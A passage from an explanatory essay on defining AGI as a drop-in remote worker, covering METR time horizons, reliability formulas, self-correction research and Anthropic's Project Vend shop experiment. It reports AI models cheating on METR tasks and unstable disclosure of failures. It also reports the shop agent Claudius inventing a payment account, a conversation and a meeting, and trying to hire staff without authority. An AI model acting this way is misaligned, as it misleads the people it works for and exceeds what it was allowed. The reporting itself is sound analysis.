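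Brynjolfsson also thought replacing workers was harder than it looked. An AI might read mammograms better than a radiologist but be unable to do the job's other 26 tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. His study with Mitchell and Rock in the 2010s found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do every task.

Defenders can answer that a definition is not a recommendation. Seismologists define a severe earthquake without wanting one, and someone who fears that workers will lose bargaining power especially needs to know when AI can replace those workers. The Daedalus story also depends on his machines doing only existing jobs. Nilsson wanted a system that people could teach new jobs, and Aschenbrenner's standard of all remote work includes research and engineering. Machines that could also invent might eventually have replaced the pots and carts with something better.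 But such machines could take the new jobs too, which makes Brynjolfsson's political worry more serious.

He concedes that narrow technologies fail on unexpected problems, while humanlike intelligence excels at them. Anyone who wants an AI to handle a month of odd invoices has reason to want humanlike flexibility.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, rejects AGI as a goal altogether. It collects definitions of AGI, including one that Suleyman published with Michael Bhaskar in 2023, which requires AI to be better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. By 2026, Suleyman was talking about "professional-grade AGI", which has to do almost everything that an ordinary professional can. A research programme that aimed at AGI as he defined it would have had to lower its target within three years.

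Critics also complain that the image of a remote worker encourages laboratories to build systems that pursue goals on their own, when a set of limited services would be safer and often just as useful. Firms may likewise ask for a worker when a limited service would meet their needs. A manufacturer, for example, has a bookkeeper because it needs correct accounts every month and for a long time only a person could produce them. If it asks for an artificial bookkeeper, it may overlook a simpler program that matches payments as they arrive and leaves very little to do at the end of the month. Defenders answer that a true drop-in worker would avoid the cost of redesigning the work. The definition also doesn't require anyone to build the most independent version of an AI, and whoever builds or buys one should decide how independent it is.

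Both complaints are about what people should build, so neither makes the definition wrong, but they do show that it is incomplete. An AI that could do things no employee can, while failing at much of an ordinary job, might change the economy enormously and never count as AGI under a replacement test. Cotra had allowed for such a system when she described her virtual human.

### Full automation has no clear edge

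Many versions of the definition include the word "fully". Aschenbrenner's AGI could fully automate his job, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "fully automate" a junior researcher's work, and one Manifold market requires that people no longer be needed for any part of any remote job. But the last bit of human involvement may be so cheap and useful that nobody ever removes it. Even advanced driverless cars have had people monitoring them remotely.

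Suppose a company sells an AI that closes the books for 10,000 manufacturers. Each manufacturer's books used to take 40 hours a month, for a total of 400,000 hours, or the full-time work of 2,500 bookkeepers. The AI gets stuck on one set of accounts in every 200, and an employee of the company needs an hour to fix each one. That is 50 hours of human work a month, less than a third of one job. At $40 an hour, it adds 20 cents to each customer's monthly bill. The company has no reason to spend a lot of money on eliminating those 50 hours, so bookkeeping might never become fully automated, even though about 2,500 bookkeepers had lost that work.

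Lowering the standard to 99% helps, but it leaves open what to count. Counting jobs would be misleading, because demand can grow as the work gets cheaper. Brynjolfsson points out that jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, yet airlines ended up employing more pilots because so many more people flew. Human hours per unit of work is a better measure. In the bookkeeping example, it falls from 40 hours to 18 seconds.

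A defender can also drop the word "fully" and compare the AI with a person, as the usual sense of a drop-in remote worker does. Human bookkeepers need help too. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about general intelligence. They expect that an AGI will have to pass a very high share of the tests at a given level, but probably not all of them, since people are generally intelligent and don't perform consistently on everything.

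The objection therefore defeats any definition that rules out all human involvement, because a machine that has taken over practically all the work could still fail to count as AGI. The comparative version withstands the objection, but applying it requires knowing how much help a human employee gets, which firms seldom measure.

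## How reliable a remote worker has to be

Comparing an AI with a human employee also requires knowing how often the employee's work is acceptable, and no laboratory's definition of AGI gives a figure for that. The 90% in the criteria posted on Manifold comes closest, but it means little without the length of the tasks, because an AI that gets nine in ten emails right may be unable to complete a month-long project.

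If the manufacturer's finance manager can tolerate one unusable set of accounts a year, the AI must succeed at the 40-hour monthly close about 92% of the time. If she can tolerate only one in ten years, it must succeed 99.2% of the time. The best-known measurements of AI come from software work and mostly use a 50% success rate, so she would have to convert them to accounting work and a higher success rate.

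### What METR measures

METR introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to emptysqua.re's blog review of the paper. AI models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit, and METR scores the results automatically. It fits a curve relating a model's success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model takes.

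Time horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The interval was wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR can't find the limit of a model's ability without tasks that the model fails.

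METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR is also least sure how long people take on the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised the task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

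How cheating is counted can matter even more. In June 2026, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts where the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. Counting those attempts as failures can only lower the estimate, and an employer would surely count them that way.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's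 staff, who scored the designs, considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can score therefore doesn't show that a model is reliable at work that calls for judgment.

### Converting a horizon into a success rate

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple way to convert one success rate into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If the horizon is h and the task has length t, then

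success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The success rate is 50% when the task length t equals h, and doubling the length squares the success rate. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an AI that can do a day's work can't necessarily do a week's.

An AI with a 16-hour horizon has a 2^(−8/16), or 71%, chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its chance of completing the 40-hour monthly close is only 18%. The horizon needed for a success rate p on a task of t hours is h = t / log₂(1/p). For 99% on an eight-hour task, the horizon must be 8 / 0.0145, or about 550 hours. On this formula, an AI that reliable at one day's work would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly 14 working weeks.

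The same calculation shows how much the well-known definitions leave unspecified. The lengths and success rates below are guesses at what an employer would accept.

| Definition | Assumed task | Assumed success rate | 50% horizon needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold list of criteria | 8 hours | 90%, as the list requires | 53 hours |
| Anthropic's former entry-level researcher | 40 hours | 80% | 124 hours |
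| Altman's remote co-worker, employed as a bookkeeper | 40 hours | 11 in 12 | 319 hours |
| Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker | 80 hours | 90% | 526 hours |
| Suleyman's professional tasks | 8 hours | 99% | 552 hours |

OpenAI's Charter is left out because it requires only that AI outperform people, so the success rate it implies is whatever people achieve. Amodei's powerful AI works for up to weeks at a time, so it belongs near Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker.

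The assumed success rate matters more than the assumed project length. If Aschenbrenner's project took one week instead of two, the required horizon would halve, but if the firm wanted a 99% success rate instead of 90%, the horizon would need to be more than ten times as long. Two people could accept his definition, agree about what current models can do, and still predict arrival dates for a drop-in worker that are years apart, because only one of them would accept a failure in every ten projects.

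### Where the formula fails

Ord's formula fits the METR data he had in 2025 fairly well, but it overestimates success on short tasks. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, whereas METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. (The technology writer Ramez Naam reads about 4 hours from METR's chart, which is still less than the formula predicts.) Kwa, West and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, where the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones. The formula makes them about 3 times shorter.

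In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a slightly more general formula, which amounts to

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original formula. When k is below 1, the risk of failure is highest near the start of a task and then falls. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, which persuaded Ord.

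With k at 0.6 and a 16-hour horizon, success on an eight-hour task falls from 71% to 63%, and the 80% horizon drops from about 5 hours to 2 hours 25 minutes. Mythos Preview's measured figure lies between the two formulas' results. A 99% success rate on an eight-hour task would take a horizon of about 9,300 hours, more than four years of full-time work, instead of 550 hours.

Nobody yet knows which figure is more accurate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and thinks that much useful work needs that level of reliability.

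Any of these curves can also mislead about how an AI fails. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that averaging over tasks of different difficulty can make the risk of failure appear to fall over time when it doesn't. Suppose that an AI's risk of failure is constant within each task, and that its half-life is 2 hours on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 85% on one-hour tasks, 48% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The curve drops steeply and then flattens because the AI fails almost all the longer hard tasks, so nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

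Repeating each task helps to tell these cases apart. An AI with a 50% chance at every task will succeed twice in a row at a quarter of them, while one that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails the rest will do so at half. METR's data look more like the second case. Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs did not show the risk of failure falling as a task went on for any model, and found some evidence that it rose for several of the strongest ones. That result depends on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data, including that a long task is like a short task continued.

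Two AIs with the same average success rate can be very different workers for an employer. If one closes the books correctly every month in 71% of firms, it is an excellent bookkeeper for those firms, and a manufacturer could find out from a few months' trial whether it was one of them. An AI that has a 71% chance of closing the books correctly each month in every firm is useless as a bookkeeper everywhere. A short trial might not reveal this, because the AI could easily succeed three months in a row before it failed.

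### Measuring more than the average

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured some of what an average success rate leaves out. (Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan are the critics who argued that AGI is not a milestone.) The paper uses "reliability" more broadly than the share of attempts that succeed, to cover whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, knows when it is likely to be wrong and avoids serious harm when it fails. These ideas come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate would not satisfy a regulator.

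The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The other simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Each model attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

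The consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because both are predictable. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability, as they defined it, improved only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Most coped well when a tool broke, but many did worse when somebody phrased the same request differently, which would be a problem for a remote worker who takes instructions from people. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

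Agents had become better at matching their stated confidence to their success rate. But on the assistant tasks, they had not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. An AI that reports 92% confidence in every monthly close, and is right 92% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the finance manager decide which month to check. If it could flag the doubtful month, she could review only that one.

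The newest agents broke the customer service test's rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be serious in a bookkeeper. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would look fine on average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that systems which act on the outside world or retain memory also need tests of whether they can recover and whether people can govern them.

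Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about AI agents in general, each model ran with only one set of scaffolding, and stronger models have appeared since. The main recommendation doesn't depend on the trend, though. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant and "yet an unacceptable autonomous system". A person who reviews an assistant's work catches its failures, so the reliability an AI needs depends on how much its work will be checked. A definition should therefore specify both.

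### How often people fail

METR's human testers provide one of the few direct comparisons between people and AI, and they did surprisingly badly. Ord estimated from METR's graph that they succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. Their 50% horizon would be shorter than GPT-5's if it were measured the way it is for AI.

METR's tests understate how reliable software engineers are at work, so they don't show that engineers are less reliable than GPT-5. According to emptysqua.re, METR's testers failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. An employee who gets stuck can ask a colleague or come back the next day. The testers were also doing somebody else's isolated task, whereas an employee usually works on a system she knows. The testers' success rate would be far too low a standard of "human-level" reliability for most jobs.

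The shape of the human curve may be a better guide. If people failed at a constant rate, those who complete half of 90-minute tasks would complete only about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but METR's testers still completed more than 20%. Hamilton estimates that k is about 0.37 for people. If a person and an AI both had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, his formula would give the person a 20% chance of completing a 160-hour task and the AI about 6%, though the person would do slightly worse than the AI on very short tasks. Ord suggested in 2025 that the human curve might flatten because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that METR's testers differed in ability, which would flatten the curve in the same way.

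### How soon 80% and 99% might follow

Gary Marcus thinks a 50% horizon is almost no evidence of dependable work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), he pointed out that Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% level, which left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and still more at 95%. He regards reliability as the main problem with generative AI and sees no evidence that the curves for high success rates will keep rising. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that even the 80% figures can make readers too confident, because the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself says that very few of them penalize mistakes and none involves working with other agents.

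METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so. In the original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

If the trends run in parallel, the delay between them depends on the doubling time. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon after two years and the 99% horizon after four. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart, which would cut the four-year delay to about two years.

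Suppose Mythos Preview's horizon really was 16 hours in March 2026 and horizons double every four months. Under Ord's original formula, reaching 99% success on eight-hour tasks would take just over five more doublings, until late 2027. With k at 0.6, it would take about nine, until spring 2029. Both dates are for tasks like METR's and assume every doubling is equally hard. But Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

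People who expect rapid progress have a good recent record of predicting AI's progress in software. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that her January 2026 forecasts for the year's progress in software engineering already looked much too conservative. This is evidence about how fast AI is improving at work like METR's, but weaker evidence about bookkeeping.

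The curve METR found also implies that success at any one kind of task can rise abruptly. By Ord's formula, an AI goes from 5% to 95% success at a task of fixed length in just under six doublings, which would take about two years at the recent pace. Workers might have very little warning. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) presented new research as contradicting the idea that AI would overtake workers this way across the economy. If success rose more gradually, AI would for years be reliable enough at many tasks to serve as an assistant whose work is checked, but not reliable enough to be a drop-in worker. Employers would also have time to learn which mistakes to look for.

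The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam found that AI reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections based on METR's measurements were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the field may need only a tenth as long. That can't explain all of it, and Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts had implied. His 16 minutes is almost the same as the 15 minutes that METR had measured at 80% success, on its own tasks, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in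 early 2025.

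## Whether it must correct itself and learn on the job

An AI that fails one in five 16-minute tasks could still finish a month's work if it caught and fixed its failures before anyone used the results. Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes 500 steps and the AI gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of getting every step right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If it makes just as many mistakes but notices and repairs 95% of them, only 0.05% of steps stay wrong, and the chance that every step ends up right rises to 0.9995^500, or about 78%.

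If the AI repaired none of its mistakes, it would have to make one-twentieth as many to have the same 78% chance of finishing a month with no uncorrected mistakes. Without repairs, halving its error rate would raise the chance only to about 8%. An AI that got 5% of its steps wrong but repaired 99% of those mistakes would also reach 78%, matching a far more accurate AI that repaired none.

This calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, per step instead of per minute. It treats the steps as independent, but an AI that misunderstands how the firm records customers' deposits will get every deposit wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, they spoil fewer months than we would expect from the 0.7%. They are also harder to repair, because the AI will approve them if it checks its work with the same misunderstanding. The calculation also counts a month as spoiled if a single mistake goes uncorrected,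 however small.

The most doubtful assumption is that repairs never do harm. If the AI also mistakenly changed one in every 500 good steps into a bad one, the chance of a clean month would fall from 78% to about 29%.

### Mistakes that nothing points out

A programmer whose code fails a test knows that something is wrong, even if she thought the code was correct. A bookkeeper knows the same when the ledger disagrees with the bank. But suppose the owner writes "leave the Harris invoice until next month", meaning that nobody should pay it yet, and the AI leaves the cost out of the accounts altogether. The ledger still agrees with the bank, and no software reports an error. The AI can catch this mistake only by rereading the message and questioning its own interpretation.

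Language models used to be bad at correcting themselves. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options often looked plausible, and asking for a review probably nudged the model into choosing one.

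When the researchers used the answer key to stop the self-correction process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. It had fixed four of its nine wrong answers. Its score could not have fallen, since nobody asked it to reconsider a correct answer. GPT-4 could repair some mistakes once somebody had found them, but it lacked a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Having copies of a model criticise one another did not solve this either. In a test with GPT-3.5, a debate that used nine responses scored 83%, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

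Those models are long out of date. Developers now teach self-correction mainly by reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for abandoning a bad line of reasoning and reaching the right answer. Substitutes that take less computation have worked less well. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on planted errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when those errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar earlier finding that models trained on examples of corrections learned to fix the mistakes of the model they were built from but not their own.

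Reinforcement learning doesn't always work either. In the second of these papers, it did not teach models that reasoned poorly in Korean to correct themselves in Korean. A model apparently needs some competence in a subject before it can see where it went wrong. Papers from September 2026 still describe self-correction as an unsolved problem. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) notes that models often miss their own mistakes in long chains of reasoning, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that they often cannot repair their reasoning without a sufficiently informative outside signal. Both rely on older studies for these claims, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

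*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested how much agents improve when they are told what is wrong with their work. Each of the benchmark's 120 professional tasks is a series of five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and scaffolding, first with a single attempt at each assignment and then in a setting where an agent that failed received a diagnosis of its errors and could revise its work once. The median gain from the diagnosis and revision was 5.3 percentage points, which is less than a manager would hope for after explaining an employee's mistakes. Part of that gain presumably came from later assignments that a successful revision had unlocked.

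The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all the assignments with this help and finished 23.3% of the ladders. The first figure understates how often it passed the assignments it reached, because an agent that fails the second assignment also loses the three after it. If Opus 5 had the same chance of passing every assignment it reached, that chance would be about 76%. This is impressive for work that spans 89 professional roles, but a bookkeeper whose accounts were still unusable a quarter of the time after somebody had explained the problem would not keep the job.

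An AI that can't repair a mistake could still report it. But *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) states in its subtitle that "failure disclosure is unstable under reinforcement learning", which developers use to teach self-correction.

### Whether an employee has to learn

Learning on the job goes further than self-correction, because a worker that fixes an error in this month's accounts must also avoid repeating it next month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that AI could not be an employee without this ability. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help him write. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which he found impressive, but they did not improve as he worked with them. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things for themselves and working out what his audience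 liked.

Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. No pupil would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. When he rewrote a few of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions improved during that session, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

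The argument matters for the drop-in definition because repeated teaching takes up a manager's time. Suppose a new bookkeeper makes 20 mistakes in her first month because she doesn't know the firm's habits, and the finance manager spends 15 minutes explaining each one. That takes five hours, or $400 of the manager's time, and the bookkeeper remembers most of it. If an AI needed the same 20 explanations every month, they would cost $4,800 a year. The AI might do better work than the bookkeeper in its first month and still not be a drop-in worker after a year.

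One remedy is to write the 20 explanations down, and Aschenbrenner's very long context would serve a similar purpose. This suits much of bookkeeping, where a fact like "the Harris account always pays two invoices at once" can be written down in full, but a great deal of an editor's sense of what will bore an audience would be lost. Patel also reported losses in software, where written memory ought to work best. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

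Others thought Patel had misjudged the obstacle. In a reply under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. He thought AIs are worse at this because they judge their own results less well and learn less from each example, but that these are differences of degree and AIs are improving on both. He also thought that something other than learning was usually the main limit, because in 2025 AI agents could not match a software engineer given only three hours, which is too little time for on-the-job learning to explain the gap. Miessler's *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* called the trouble a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel had not learned to use the tools fully.

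Greenblatt's point about judging results is the more important one, because self-correction and learning on the job both depend on it. For example, a worker who can't tell that the Harris invoice went wrong can't correct it or learn from the mistake.

In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang described three ways for an AI to get the background a job requires. Someone can write it all down for each project. The AI can gather it, although some of it is known only to people the AI would have to talk to. Or the AI can learn by doing the work, but only as fast as the work happens, since the only way to get experience of releasing a product is to release one. He expected the growth in time horizons to break from its trend once jobs needed more background than scaffolding could supply.

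### What the 2026 tests found

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning from ability in *Continual Learning Bench*. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table and column names. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores better the fewer it needs, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

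The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question, and measured the gain from experience as a share of the possible improvement. For example, a system that scored 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience would have gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full work history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead, and a more elaborate memory system gained 8.6% while costing more than any other system in the test.

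These results count against both sides. Patel was too pessimistic in saying that users are stuck with a model's out-of-the-box abilities, because experience plainly helped. But the dedicated memory tools did worse than keeping everything in context, and a firm's records will eventually outgrow any context. The agents also tended to hold on to early, mistaken beliefs after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong.

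Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues say that memory features are already widely used, while methods that change the model itself after release are still at the research stage. They argue that evaluators should stop assuming an AI stays the same after release, because the performance and safety of an AI that learns from experience can change. An employer would have the same worry, since an AI that passed a trial in January might behave differently in June.

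Patel expected gradual progress. In a December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicted that laboratories would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people at it might take another five to ten years. In the forum copy, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also pointed to the companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this training would be unnecessary if models were about to learn on the job. His argument is suggestive, but a laboratory might pay for such training simply because its customers want the skill this year.

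The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the wider question to experts, asking what stood between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, described the position as of September 2025 and identified eight limitations. The summary in AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) covers six:

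- work that is hard to verify
- tasks that take people a long time
- complex environments
- reliability
- adaptability, or "learning on the job"
- original insight

Verification and self-correction are closely connected. Researchers can easily reward a model for correct code or mathematics, but the results of a business decision may take years to appear and be hard to trace to the decision. Training has therefore helped most where outside signals of success were already plentiful. AISI mainly interviewed people who thought scaling up language models would be enough to reach AGI, so its list probably understates the doubts in the field. Even so, some interviewees believed AGI would be impossible unless models kept learning after release.

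### Project Vend

AISI's evidence that AI struggled in realistic settings included an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, and dealt with suppliers and customers. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, filled the shelves. Claudius had tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit into its context.

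It lost money. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become popular among the staff, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it did not act on the offer and said only that it would keep the request in mind.

An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes. Although it had a place to write this down, it was offering the codes again within days.

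Claudius's strangest recovery came at the start of April. It had invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff objected that it had no body, it became alarmed and repeatedly emailed Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after recording a meeting that never took place, in which security explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. Claudius had corrected its behavior but had a false explanation of what went wrong, and Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it ended.

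For the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and improved the scaffolding. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, which gave it an outside signal when it was about to sell at a loss. It could also take payment before ordering. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Because the new models and tools were introduced together, the profits don't show how much each contributed.

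Giving Claudius a manager helped much less. Anthropic installed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The 2023 debates between copies of GPT-3.5 had a similar limitation.

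People caught the remaining mistakes. The two AIs were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, and another employee pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius also announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, based on votes it had not seen, and the people overseeing the project had to take the post back. None of these mistakes would have shown up as a loss in the inventory system. To catch them, Claudius needed someone who knew the law, the limits of its authority, or that a colleague might be joking.

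The customers were unusually mischievous, so this was a harsh test of everyday competence. It was a fairer test of a job that involves money, since firms do receive false invoices and emails from people pretending to be the boss. Anthropic concluded that the models still needed "a great deal of human support".

Andon Labs has since gone further, opening AI-run shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. Fortune (2026) reported that one agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers by itself. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, has done poorly. One reason is that Luna ordered too much stock, as described in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Good Morning America reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of it, in premises that cost about $7,500 a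 month. New shops run by people often lose money too, and the founders told the programme that they had opened this one early partly to measure how such systems fail.

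## How much supervision, access and discretion it is assumed to have

Andon Labs let Luna run a shop with no human decision-maker. Most employers give a new remote worker less freedom and more help. A bookkeeper who joins the manufacturer and works from home gets logins for the ledger and the bank. A finance manager assigns and reviews her work, and she can ask questions. She is also accountable for the results, so if money goes missing, the firm can dismiss her or take her to court.

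### What the definitions provide

Aschenbrenner's definition covers access and supervision most fully. His AI uses the firm's email, documents and software and messages its colleagues, so it can presumably ask them questions. Anthropic compared its models with an employee who had the same information and access. Altman's word "coworker" implies a manager without describing one. OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention access or management, and neither does an early definition from 1997 quoted in METR's *AGI*. That definition requires AI to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", and a system could be usable even if a person operated it the whole time.

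None of these definitions makes the AI responsible for its work. The finance manager or the vendor has to answer for the accounts and will want to check them closely. A capable AI may therefore get more supervision than an equally capable person, so a fair comparison should use the supervision each needs rather than what it gets.

A reasonable middle standard between no help and constant help is to treat the AI as a firm treats a human contractor. A contractor gets a brief, the files and logins for the job, and the name of someone who can answer questions. The client reviews the finished work but doesn't closely supervise the contractor along the way. This standard is a little more demanding than comparison with a long-serving employee in that a contractor has less background to draw on, but a little less demanding in that a contractor takes on a defined piece of work and needn't work out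 what the firm should do next.

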